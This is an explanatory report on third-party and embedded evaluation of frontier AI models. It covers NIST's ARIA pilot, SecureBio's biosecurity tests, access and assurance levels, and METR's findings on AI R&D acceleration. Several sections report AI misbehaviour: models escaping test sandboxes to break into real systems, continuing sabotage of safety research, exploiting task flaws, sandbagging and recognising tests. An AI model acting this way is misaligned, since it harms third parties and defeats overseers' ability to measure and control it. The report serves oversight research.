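| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field test, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field test, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns aren't comparable, because each covers a different application with a different task. *Branching Out* (2025) adds that the pilot scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, so nobody should use them to rank models. Comparing scores within a column is more informative. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst score from the three kinds of test. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts, which made it look more than twice as risky as the field test did. There were only eight of these prompts, and one asked for hamburgers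 "the more raw, the better", so one or two strange prompts could explain much of the gap. For the television application, the field test gave the worse result.

NIST always meant the pilot to be small, and in 2024 it planned a first full evaluation with far more testers. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, NIST invited comments on a draft method that organisations could use to design their own assessments. In September 2026 it published a planning manual on the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. A good CoRIx score would not be official approval, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification.

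### When raters disagree

The annotators and users in the ARIA field test gave different scores, and averaging them assumes that both groups were judging the same thing. Users of the trip planner saw less risk than the annotators did, perhaps because someone planning a trip at a desk can't tell that a bus route doesn't exist. Users of the television application saw more risk than the annotators did. They gave it 0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but 5 out of 10 for each of unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction. An application that avoided spoilers by saying too little would get scores like these. The combined score of 4.29 doesn't show this pattern. The users' overall score of 5.00 doesn't either, because it matches the median of their five ratings, which the spoiler rating didn't affect.

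Some disagreement is error that a second look will settle, as when one pharmacist misses a decimal point and another doesn't. Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. When NIST's annotators first judged whether applications had broken the rules, 29% of their definite answers were yes. In a smaller set of calibrated judgments, the figure was 18%. The two sets may have covered different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole drop.

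Other disagreements remain after raters reconsider their scores. Pharmacists in two countries may disagree on whether a chatbot should discuss contraception with a 15-year-old, and each group may be right about its own customers. Evaluators can check for this by having the same people rate some replies twice and comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them. If raters are consistent and agree with their own group but not with the other, more rater training won't remove the difference, and probably shouldn't. On a scale of 0 to 10, five scores of 0 and five of 10 have the same average as ten scores of 5, but only the first result means that a reply suits one group and offends another.

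When raters differ in expertise, whose judgment should prevail depends on the question. A pharmacist's opinion on a dose should override a customer's, but a customer's report of not understanding the reply should override the pharmacist's belief that it was clear. Reporting the pharmacist's and customer's judgments separately is better than averaging them.

Automated judges are usually validated against people, so these problems affect them too. In ImpactBench, the automated judge matched the experts' majority vote in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, or 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing the judge with a majority vote also hides the experts' disagreements with one another.

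### Defining what a test covers

Evaluators can disagree about the scope of a test as well as about the answers. A company might advertise a chatbot as safe for patient care when the test was almost entirely about medical records. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, propose to prevent this by defining the scope in a form that a computer can check. An ontology is a formal map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Their method uses one ontology for the subject, such as infectious disease, and another for the evaluation process, which stays the same across subjects. It has six steps:

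1. Experts map the subject, add local facts and state who will use the system and what is out of scope.
2. They turn broad requirements into criteria that someone can check against a reply, and give more weight to criteria whose failure would do more harm.
3. They derive realistic situations from the map. Software rejects impossible ones, such as a patient who is immune to measles without vaccination or infection.
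4. They run the test.
5. Experts record a pass, a fail or "cannot be determined" for each criterion, with the evidence.
6. They report coverage and performance separately.

Coverage is the weight of the criteria that have a recorded outcome, divided by the weight of all the criteria that apply:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{\text{covered}} w(a)}{\sum_{\text{all}} w(a)}$$

Here $w(a)$ is the weight of criterion $a$. Suppose the pharmacy has four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the one weighted 5 is that the chatbot asks how much a child weighs. If the testers check only the other three and the chatbot passes them all, its pass rate is 100% but coverage is 50%. Readers who see both figures can tell that half of the total weight is still untested.

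However, the pass rate counts every criterion equally. If the testers check all four criteria and the chatbot fails only on the child's weight, coverage is 100% and the pass rate is 75%, although the failed criterion carries half the total weighting. Hollek and colleagues also treat the outcome percentages as exact counts that need no margin of error, but the verdict on each criterion depends on a sample of prompts, and different prompts could change it. Reporting a weighted pass rate and the number of prompts behind each verdict would help with both problems.

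The method is new, and its worked example is a hypothetical public health chatbot in a measles outbreak. The evaluation has 62% coverage, within which 71% of criteria passed, 22% failed and 7% were undetermined. The experts in the example judge the chatbot unfit to launch. In practice, the method will depend heavily on whether experts can agree on the map and the weights.

### Whether a result carries over

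Declaring a test's scope is consistent with what Kalkar and colleagues propose, which is to tie each finding to a particular version and setting. Two of that team work at Humane Intelligence, as do Hollek and Kumar. There is good evidence that results depend on the setting. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the surrounding product added almost 11 points. Adding members of the public made an even larger difference in the Oxford trial.

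Repeating an evaluation for every setting and model update is expensive. If the pharmacy chain offers its chatbot in four languages, on a website and by phone, and the developer updates the model every month, testing each combination after each update would take 96 evaluations a year. A trial with 1,298 people would not be feasible for most of them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many organisations lack the resources to design even one assessment themselves.

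Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluation should be proportionate to risk. They would consider how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether existing oversight is enough. Sometimes a developer's internal tests would do. A chatbot that gives opening hours would need very little testing, which removes much of the cost.

Testing also costs less if evaluators retest only what a change could affect. If a pharmacy chain moves a model from its website to its phone line, the model's knowledge of maximum doses should stay the same, so the chain needn't repeat that test. But callers can't reread a spoken reply, so the chain should check again whether people understand it. Evaluators should share failures more widely than passes. If one pharmacy finds that a model confuses adult and children's doses, every other pharmacy using the model can check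 for that fault in an afternoon.

The hardest case is a small health charity whose chatbot could do serious harm but which can't afford a proper evaluation. Shared materials would help. Hollek and colleagues suggest that one map of vaccine education could serve Senegal, Peru, Nigeria and India, with local facts added for each. Kim and colleagues offer standard interview questions and a scoring guide, which they have tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing. Such tools still require some skill. In the small, brief pilot of *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a workflow for building contextual tests, some users had difficulties, possibly because they were unfamiliar with ideas such as rubrics.

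The charity could reasonably rely on a shared test for medical knowledge and try the chatbot with 30 of its own clients. Even if nothing went wrong with those 30, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The charity would therefore have to keep reading real conversations after launch, when it would get most of the evidence about its own clients.

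## Outside testing before a model is released

A customer such as a pharmacy chain can test a model only after the developer has released it, which is too late to prevent some dangers. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would need to know before the public could use it. Several developers therefore give outside testers a version of the model shortly before launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological misuse, has published accounts of two such tests in 2026, both on OpenAI models.

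### Agreeing the terms

Outside assessors sign a contract before they test an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that its assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company offers all of them payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and payment never depends on the result. SecureBio, which follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses the arrangement in each public report.

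The two sides also have to settle the scope, meaning which dangers the tester will look for. SecureBio insists on choosing its own methods, but it complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often define the scope themselves and that access varies between developers. A narrow scope can produce a report that is accurate but unhelpful. Testers who agree to ask only about viruses, for instance, won't discover that the model is good at running laboratory robots.

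SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and forbids developers from training on any of its tests. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, it may have seen the shared ones in training. Developers receive only summary scores, because a list of failed questions would show them exactly what to train on.

### What SecureBio tested

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* focuses on the checkpoint that OpenAI called representative of the launch version, and on a "railfree" variant of it that does not refuse requests. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. SecureBio could therefore use the representative checkpoint to see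 what users would get if the filters failed, and the railfree variant to see what they would get if the model's trained refusals failed too.

SecureBio used four sets of hard questions to measure the model's knowledge of biology and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. It also gave the model longer tasks to carry out as an agent, such as rebuilding a published biological software tool from the paper describing it. Staff with expertise in virology and related fields also questioned the railfree variant directly. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

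The launch candidate beat every human expert on all four question sets, and every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. Its gains on the longer tasks were mostly smaller. SecureBio's experts judged that the model could meaningfully help specialists with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but its poor judgment meant a person still had to guide it.

One task tested whether the model could defeat the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. The launch candidate refused. The railfree variant set a new record, although a criminal would find its approach inconvenient to use. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would have learned nothing about the underlying ability.

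SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, or six weekdays. OpenAI had turned off the filters, but the checkpoints still refused requests, as they had learned to do in training. SecureBio reports that the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that it was hard to draw conclusions from the rest. Three experts also questioned the model for about 22 hours in total. They did not systematically try jailbreaks, so SecureBio could not say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

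### From draft to system card

SecureBio shows its draft to the developer before publication so the developer can identify confidential business information to remove. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer cannot have a result removed for being unfavourable, and SecureBio must state in the published report whether any cuts affect the conclusions. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker.

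The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 give the company more control. They require an assessor to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The terms cover individual versions of a model, so results from a railfree variant would apparently remain confidential even after the ordinary version was released. SecureBio did publish such results, so either OpenAI approved their publication or SecureBio has less restrictive terms. If OpenAI's approval was needed, a less cooperative company could have refused.

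The developer then usually summarises the outside testing in its system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards that accompanies the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports SecureBio's main scores and its conclusion that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. On the task of rebuilding software tools, the card gives 85% for the railfree variant and 82% for GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's own summary gives 82% for the launch candidate, GPT-5.6 Sol, which therefore seems only to have matched GPT-5.5.

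The card's passage on SecureBio also leaves out a less favourable result. OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organisations on 26 June, and SecureBio then tested its biology safeguards. The model responded correctly to 99% of safe questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, so the result may have come too late to include. Readers could still find the figure because SecureBio has a policy of publishing its own reports.

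### What outside tests are for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, lists three purposes for outside assessments. They can check the developer's own evaluations (confirmation), apply independent methods to its claims (robustness), and add expertise or staff that it lacks (supplementation).

SecureBio both checked one of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and added new tests. OpenAI had run a set of SecureBio's virology questions itself and got a score of 55.5%. SecureBio got 53.5%, close enough for the two scores to confirm each other. SecureBio also tested the model on longer tasks that OpenAI had not designed, and its virologists contributed experience that few software companies have.

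None of these purposes gives an outsider the power to delay a release, and Hurel and colleagues note that the Forum regards outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. SecureBio's findings probably didn't change how OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had already crossed OpenAI's warning threshold on three of the company's four tests of whether it could help novices, and OpenAI had decided to treat it as a high biological risk.

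Outsiders' influence is easier to see in the case of gpt-oss, a set of OpenAI models with downloadable weights. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous these models could become if a malicious person retrained them. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed parts of the experiment in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. Most system cards would be more useful with a list like that, because readers could see whether the developer had acted on each finding.

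### Three levels of access

Testers can assess only what the developer lets them see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one before.

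| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Put questions to it and read its answers and reasoning, including in versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts about training data, instructions and internal tests, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Retrain it on their own data and see how probable it considers each possible next word | Detailed methods of internal tests, and settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
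| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter its internal calculations, and test the filters directly | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They match these levels to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently. They think developers can already achieve AL2. They found no public evidence that an outside evaluator had tested a closed model with white-box access.

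SecureBio's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly basic by this scale, since several checkpoints, a variant without refusals and disabled filters all belong to AL1. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, less than a third of the minimum time. Short tests are common. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How shallow access misleads

A test produces a false negative when it misses a dangerous ability the model has. Refusals can cause this, as they would have in the DNA-screening task, and so can chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, a tester who can only ask the question and read the reply has about a 37% chance of never seeing that answer in 1,000 attempts.

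A tester who can see the model's word probabilities could read off the 0.1% after asking once. This works less well for long answers, because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in countless ways, each with its own tiny probability. Retraining the model on a few relevant examples may reveal more in such cases.

A false positive is the opposite error, in which testers credit a model with an ability it doesn't have. Evaluators short of time are more likely to make this mistake because they can't check apparent successes. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in some tasks, and when those successes were excluded, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Without time for that review, METR would have reported an estimate more than twice as high.

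Missing information can also lead to false positives. If the developer doesn't explain which tools and safeguards the public version will have, a tester may conclude that the product can do something that only an unprotected version can do. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents do little for a tester who has only a few days to read them. Documents also can't replace a look inside the model, since some hidden flaws are very hard to find otherwise.

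### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, concentrates on how evaluators should run a test and what they should report. Much of it concerns the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. A good harness can enable a model to finish a long task that it would otherwise abandon. OpenAI recommends choosing the harness according to the claim that the test is meant to support:

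- To estimate what a model can do, use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set of them.
- To test safeguards, build the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

A model's score also depends on how much text it can process during a test. When AISI let models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million in its simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says that evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound. They should also consider reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $50 an attempt, a model that succeeds only 2% of the time would cost an attacker $2,500 per success.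 That is very little to someone planning to rob a bank, so a low success rate doesn't show that a model is harmless.

The playbook also asks evaluators to explain how they checked for problems that distort scores, and how any problems they found affected the result. A score can be too high because the model exploited a shortcut or had already seen the answers. It can be too low because the model refused, the task was impossible, or the model deliberately did badly (which researchers call sandbagging).

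OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use Codex too. That is sensible for estimating what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and SecureBio reports scores both with and without Codex. It is more questionable for comparing different companies' models, since a developer's harness may suit its own models best.

OpenAI commits to giving evaluators advice on elicitation and, where they need it, access to models' reasoning. But the playbook sets no minimum time for testing and does not discuss the right to publish. SecureBio had only six weekdays with GPT-5.5, which is compatible with all of the playbook's advice on reporting. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test a model's behavioural tendencies, and these tests are the most affected when a model detects that it is being tested.

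### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. In a capability test, this matters only if the model then underperforms. Apollo Research checked for that by giving GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model's reasoning showed clear signs of recognising an evaluation in 52% of these samples, compared with none without this incentive to underperform, but it still scored at least 99.6% on each of the three versions of the test. There is therefore little reason to suspect that GPT-5.5 was hiding its abilities in other tests.

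Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage in ordinary research tasks, but in 3.2% of samples it found signs that the model knew it was being tested. In a harder version, AISI gave the model tasks in which sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time and showed awareness of the test in 9% of samples.

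On the pessimistic assumption that every sample with signs of awareness would have ended in sabotage if the model had thought the situation was real, the sabotage rates would be about 3% in the ordinary tasks and at most 10% in the harder version. These are much higher than zero and 1%, but they still rule out a model that usually sabotages such work.

This calculation fails if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol explicitly recognised tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. It warns that the newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be harder to see. Another of Apollo's results is somewhat reassuring. In one test for sandbagging, the model completely misjudged the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, which would make it hard to tailor its behaviour to what the testers wanted.

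OpenAI's partial solution is to have the new model write the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations, so that the test resembles real use. Reasoning about tests and grading was extremely rare in these replays, although GPT-5.6 Sol did more of it than GPT-5.5 in several other evaluations. A good result on the replays is therefore better evidence about everyday behaviour than one on an obvious test. But everyday conversations contain few opportunities to sabotage research, so developers still need artificial tests for rare and serious dangers.

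In METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was a bigger problem than the model recognizing that it was being tested. The model broke the rules of METR's software tasks so often that METR did not consider its measurement of the model's time horizon robust. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but based that judgment on other evaluations and on incident reports that OpenAI had supplied. When an outside test fails in this way, the evaluator can become more dependent on information from the developer.

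### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give every tester full access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, held three workshops and consulted 39 experts about the risks of such access. They list seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, discovery of ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended.

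Deeper access brings greater risks. Word probabilities make a tester's estimates more precise but can also reveal a model's size and design, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that an evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

Google develops its own models, so it has an interest in limiting access. Even so, one of the report's main recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Hurel and colleagues would instead give testers only the access they need, for a fixed period. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through a controlled connection, or invite them to its offices, as companies with embedded assessors do.

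These measures prevent theft better than they keep a model's weaknesses secret. Testers have to learn how a safeguard fails in order to report it, and login rules can't stop them from sharing what they learned. To reduce that risk, developers have to rely on contracts, careful choice of testers and quick repairs.

### Tests that reached real systems

Models can be a security risk while they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had escaped an outside partner's test environment and compromised real systems.

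The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to BTW Media, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached one company's systems in four runs and accessed login details and live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. An internal Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application before it stopped.

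Anthropic said it had found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models apparently continued their assigned exercise, but against real targets. The company stopped the affected cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later. It promised better monitoring, stronger checks on the firms that run its tests, and an outside review.

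Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The automated search in its internal review had missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed them in August only because they were assembling records to share with METR for an outside review.

Other testers had similar problems. The GPT-5.6 system card mentions that when the model faced an impossible task at AISI, it ran code on an external service and set off a security alert. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had seen its models act outside the intended limits of a test. The same day, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing a stray connection would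 not have prevented that incident.

In Anthropic's incidents and AISI's, the models were running without their cyber safeguards. Testers need such versions because refusals would hide what a model can do, but those versions are also the most dangerous if something goes wrong. If a test is supposed to be cut off from the internet, the evaluator can check by trying to connect from inside the environment before each batch of runs. This would take little effort and would probably have revealed the open connection at Irregular. A test that needs the live internet is harder to make safe. Someone has to watch the model in real time and be able to stop it, which adds work to a test that may have only a week to run.

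## Assessments carried out inside the developer

A tester who has a model for one week sees only what it does in that week. The developer knows far more, including how it trained the model, what its staff use the model for, and how capable the unreleased versions are. In 2026 a few evaluators began working inside AI companies to examine this information.

### What inside access adds

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for an assessment at OpenAI, each of which needs different evidence. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control.

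| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did training encourage subversion? | Training data and copies of the model saved during training |
| Can tests draw it out? | The model itself and the developer's earlier test results |
| Has it happened while staff were using the model? | Records of internal use and alerts from monitoring |
| Would anyone detect the reasoning behind it? | The model's full reasoning and the monitoring systems |

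A pre-release tester can try to provoke subversion but can say little about how the model was trained or is used internally. Training records can show where a behaviour came from. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what the user asked for. Someone with only the finished model might notice this tendency but wouldn't know that more of the same training was likely to strengthen it.

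Access to unreleased models lets evaluators test them earlier than they otherwise could. A developer's staff may use a model for months before launch, and some models never launch. If a model damages the company's systems or its safety research during this internal use, a test in the week before release comes too late.

Interviews help evaluators find out what to ask for. An engineer may know that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run, or that the team stopped trusting a particular test. An evaluator who reads only documents the company selected may never learn of either.

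### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what testers can do with a model. The assurance levels also reflect how much of the company an audit covers, how long it lasts, and how much its conclusions depend on the company's honesty.

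| Level | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, largely trusting the information the company supplies |
| AAL-2 | Examine the company's practices too, with deeper access to internal records and staff, and check more of its claims |
| AAL-3 | Keep extensive access over a long period and rely much less on the company's word |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them |

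Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as roughly the best current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. SecureBio's week-long assessment of GPT-5.5 belongs at AAL-1 because it covered one model and one kind of danger.

### Reviewing a developer's argument

The simplest use of a developer's internal material is to check an argument the developer has already written. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, so METR could also comment on what the company had cut from the public version.

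METR's next review, published in May, was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models that automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low for Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result by 5 percentage points in a survey of 20 people. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research well before they could do all of it.

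METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but it probably would have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. If a reviewer had reported only a verdict of "low risk", readers wouldn't have learned that Anthropic's argument didn't support it.

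This review also belongs at AAL-1. METR examined one section of one document, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of that evidence in other collaborations. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### METR's assessment of faster research at Anthropic

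METR went much further. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and gathered evidence on their own question of whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The worry is a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the internal data covered several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased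 models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it matches progress on messier work. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

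| Estimate | Recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the public figures alone don't settle the matter. METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers' models: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks are also close to saturation.

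Inside access affected the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that account, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the contributions to speed simply add up, progress that is now twice as fast as before would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. It also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

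Of the cases here, this assessment comes closest to AAL-2, because METR could combine internal records and interviews to reach its own conclusion. It falls short of an audit of the whole company. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on that division, so readers have only the company's own account of it.

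### What readers lose when the developer redacts

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. The missing evidence included estimates of progress in training methods, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

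The redactions leave readers with figures to judge whether progress has accelerated, but almost none to judge how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the full report.

Cotra tried to work out from the public result how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. Suppose that better methods supplied a share $s$ of the earlier growth, and that computing power keeps growing as before. For overall progress to double, methods must improve $m$ times as fast, where

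$$(1-s)+sm=2$$

If $s$ is between a half and two-thirds, $m$ is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra starts with this estimate of $m$, then widens it to between 2 and 3, and assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding better methods. Under that assumption, labour has to increase by a factor of $m^2$, or 4 to 9. Cotra settles on about 10, because the easiest improvements get used up faster when research speeds up.

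Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. This agreement is weak support, because METR criticised the February survey partly on the grounds that people find it hard to judge such effects. The calculation is also very sensitive to the starting figure. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models, the same steps (before the allowance for used-up ideas) give only about a threefold increase in labour. The redacted evidence might show which estimate is closer to the truth.

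Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was also more informative in its private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

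That distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That case would have been much harder for METR to make without the private version.

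Anthropic's reason for redacting is credible, as a rival could learn a lot from a list of which training methods had worked. But the company also has an interest in how the public sees its risks. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One remedy is to show the full text to someone who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests Congress, which could subpoena it.

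### The September pledges

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger outside assessment and urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Shortly before the two executives' statements, details of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had alarmed many people in the field.

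On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace but can still require redactions. METR's assessment of faster research had started two months earlier and overlapped with the new arrangement for only two weeks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

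### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The company presented it as part of meeting its commitments under a White House accord. The assessors' tasks differ:

- Apollo Research looks for subversion in training, tests and internal use.
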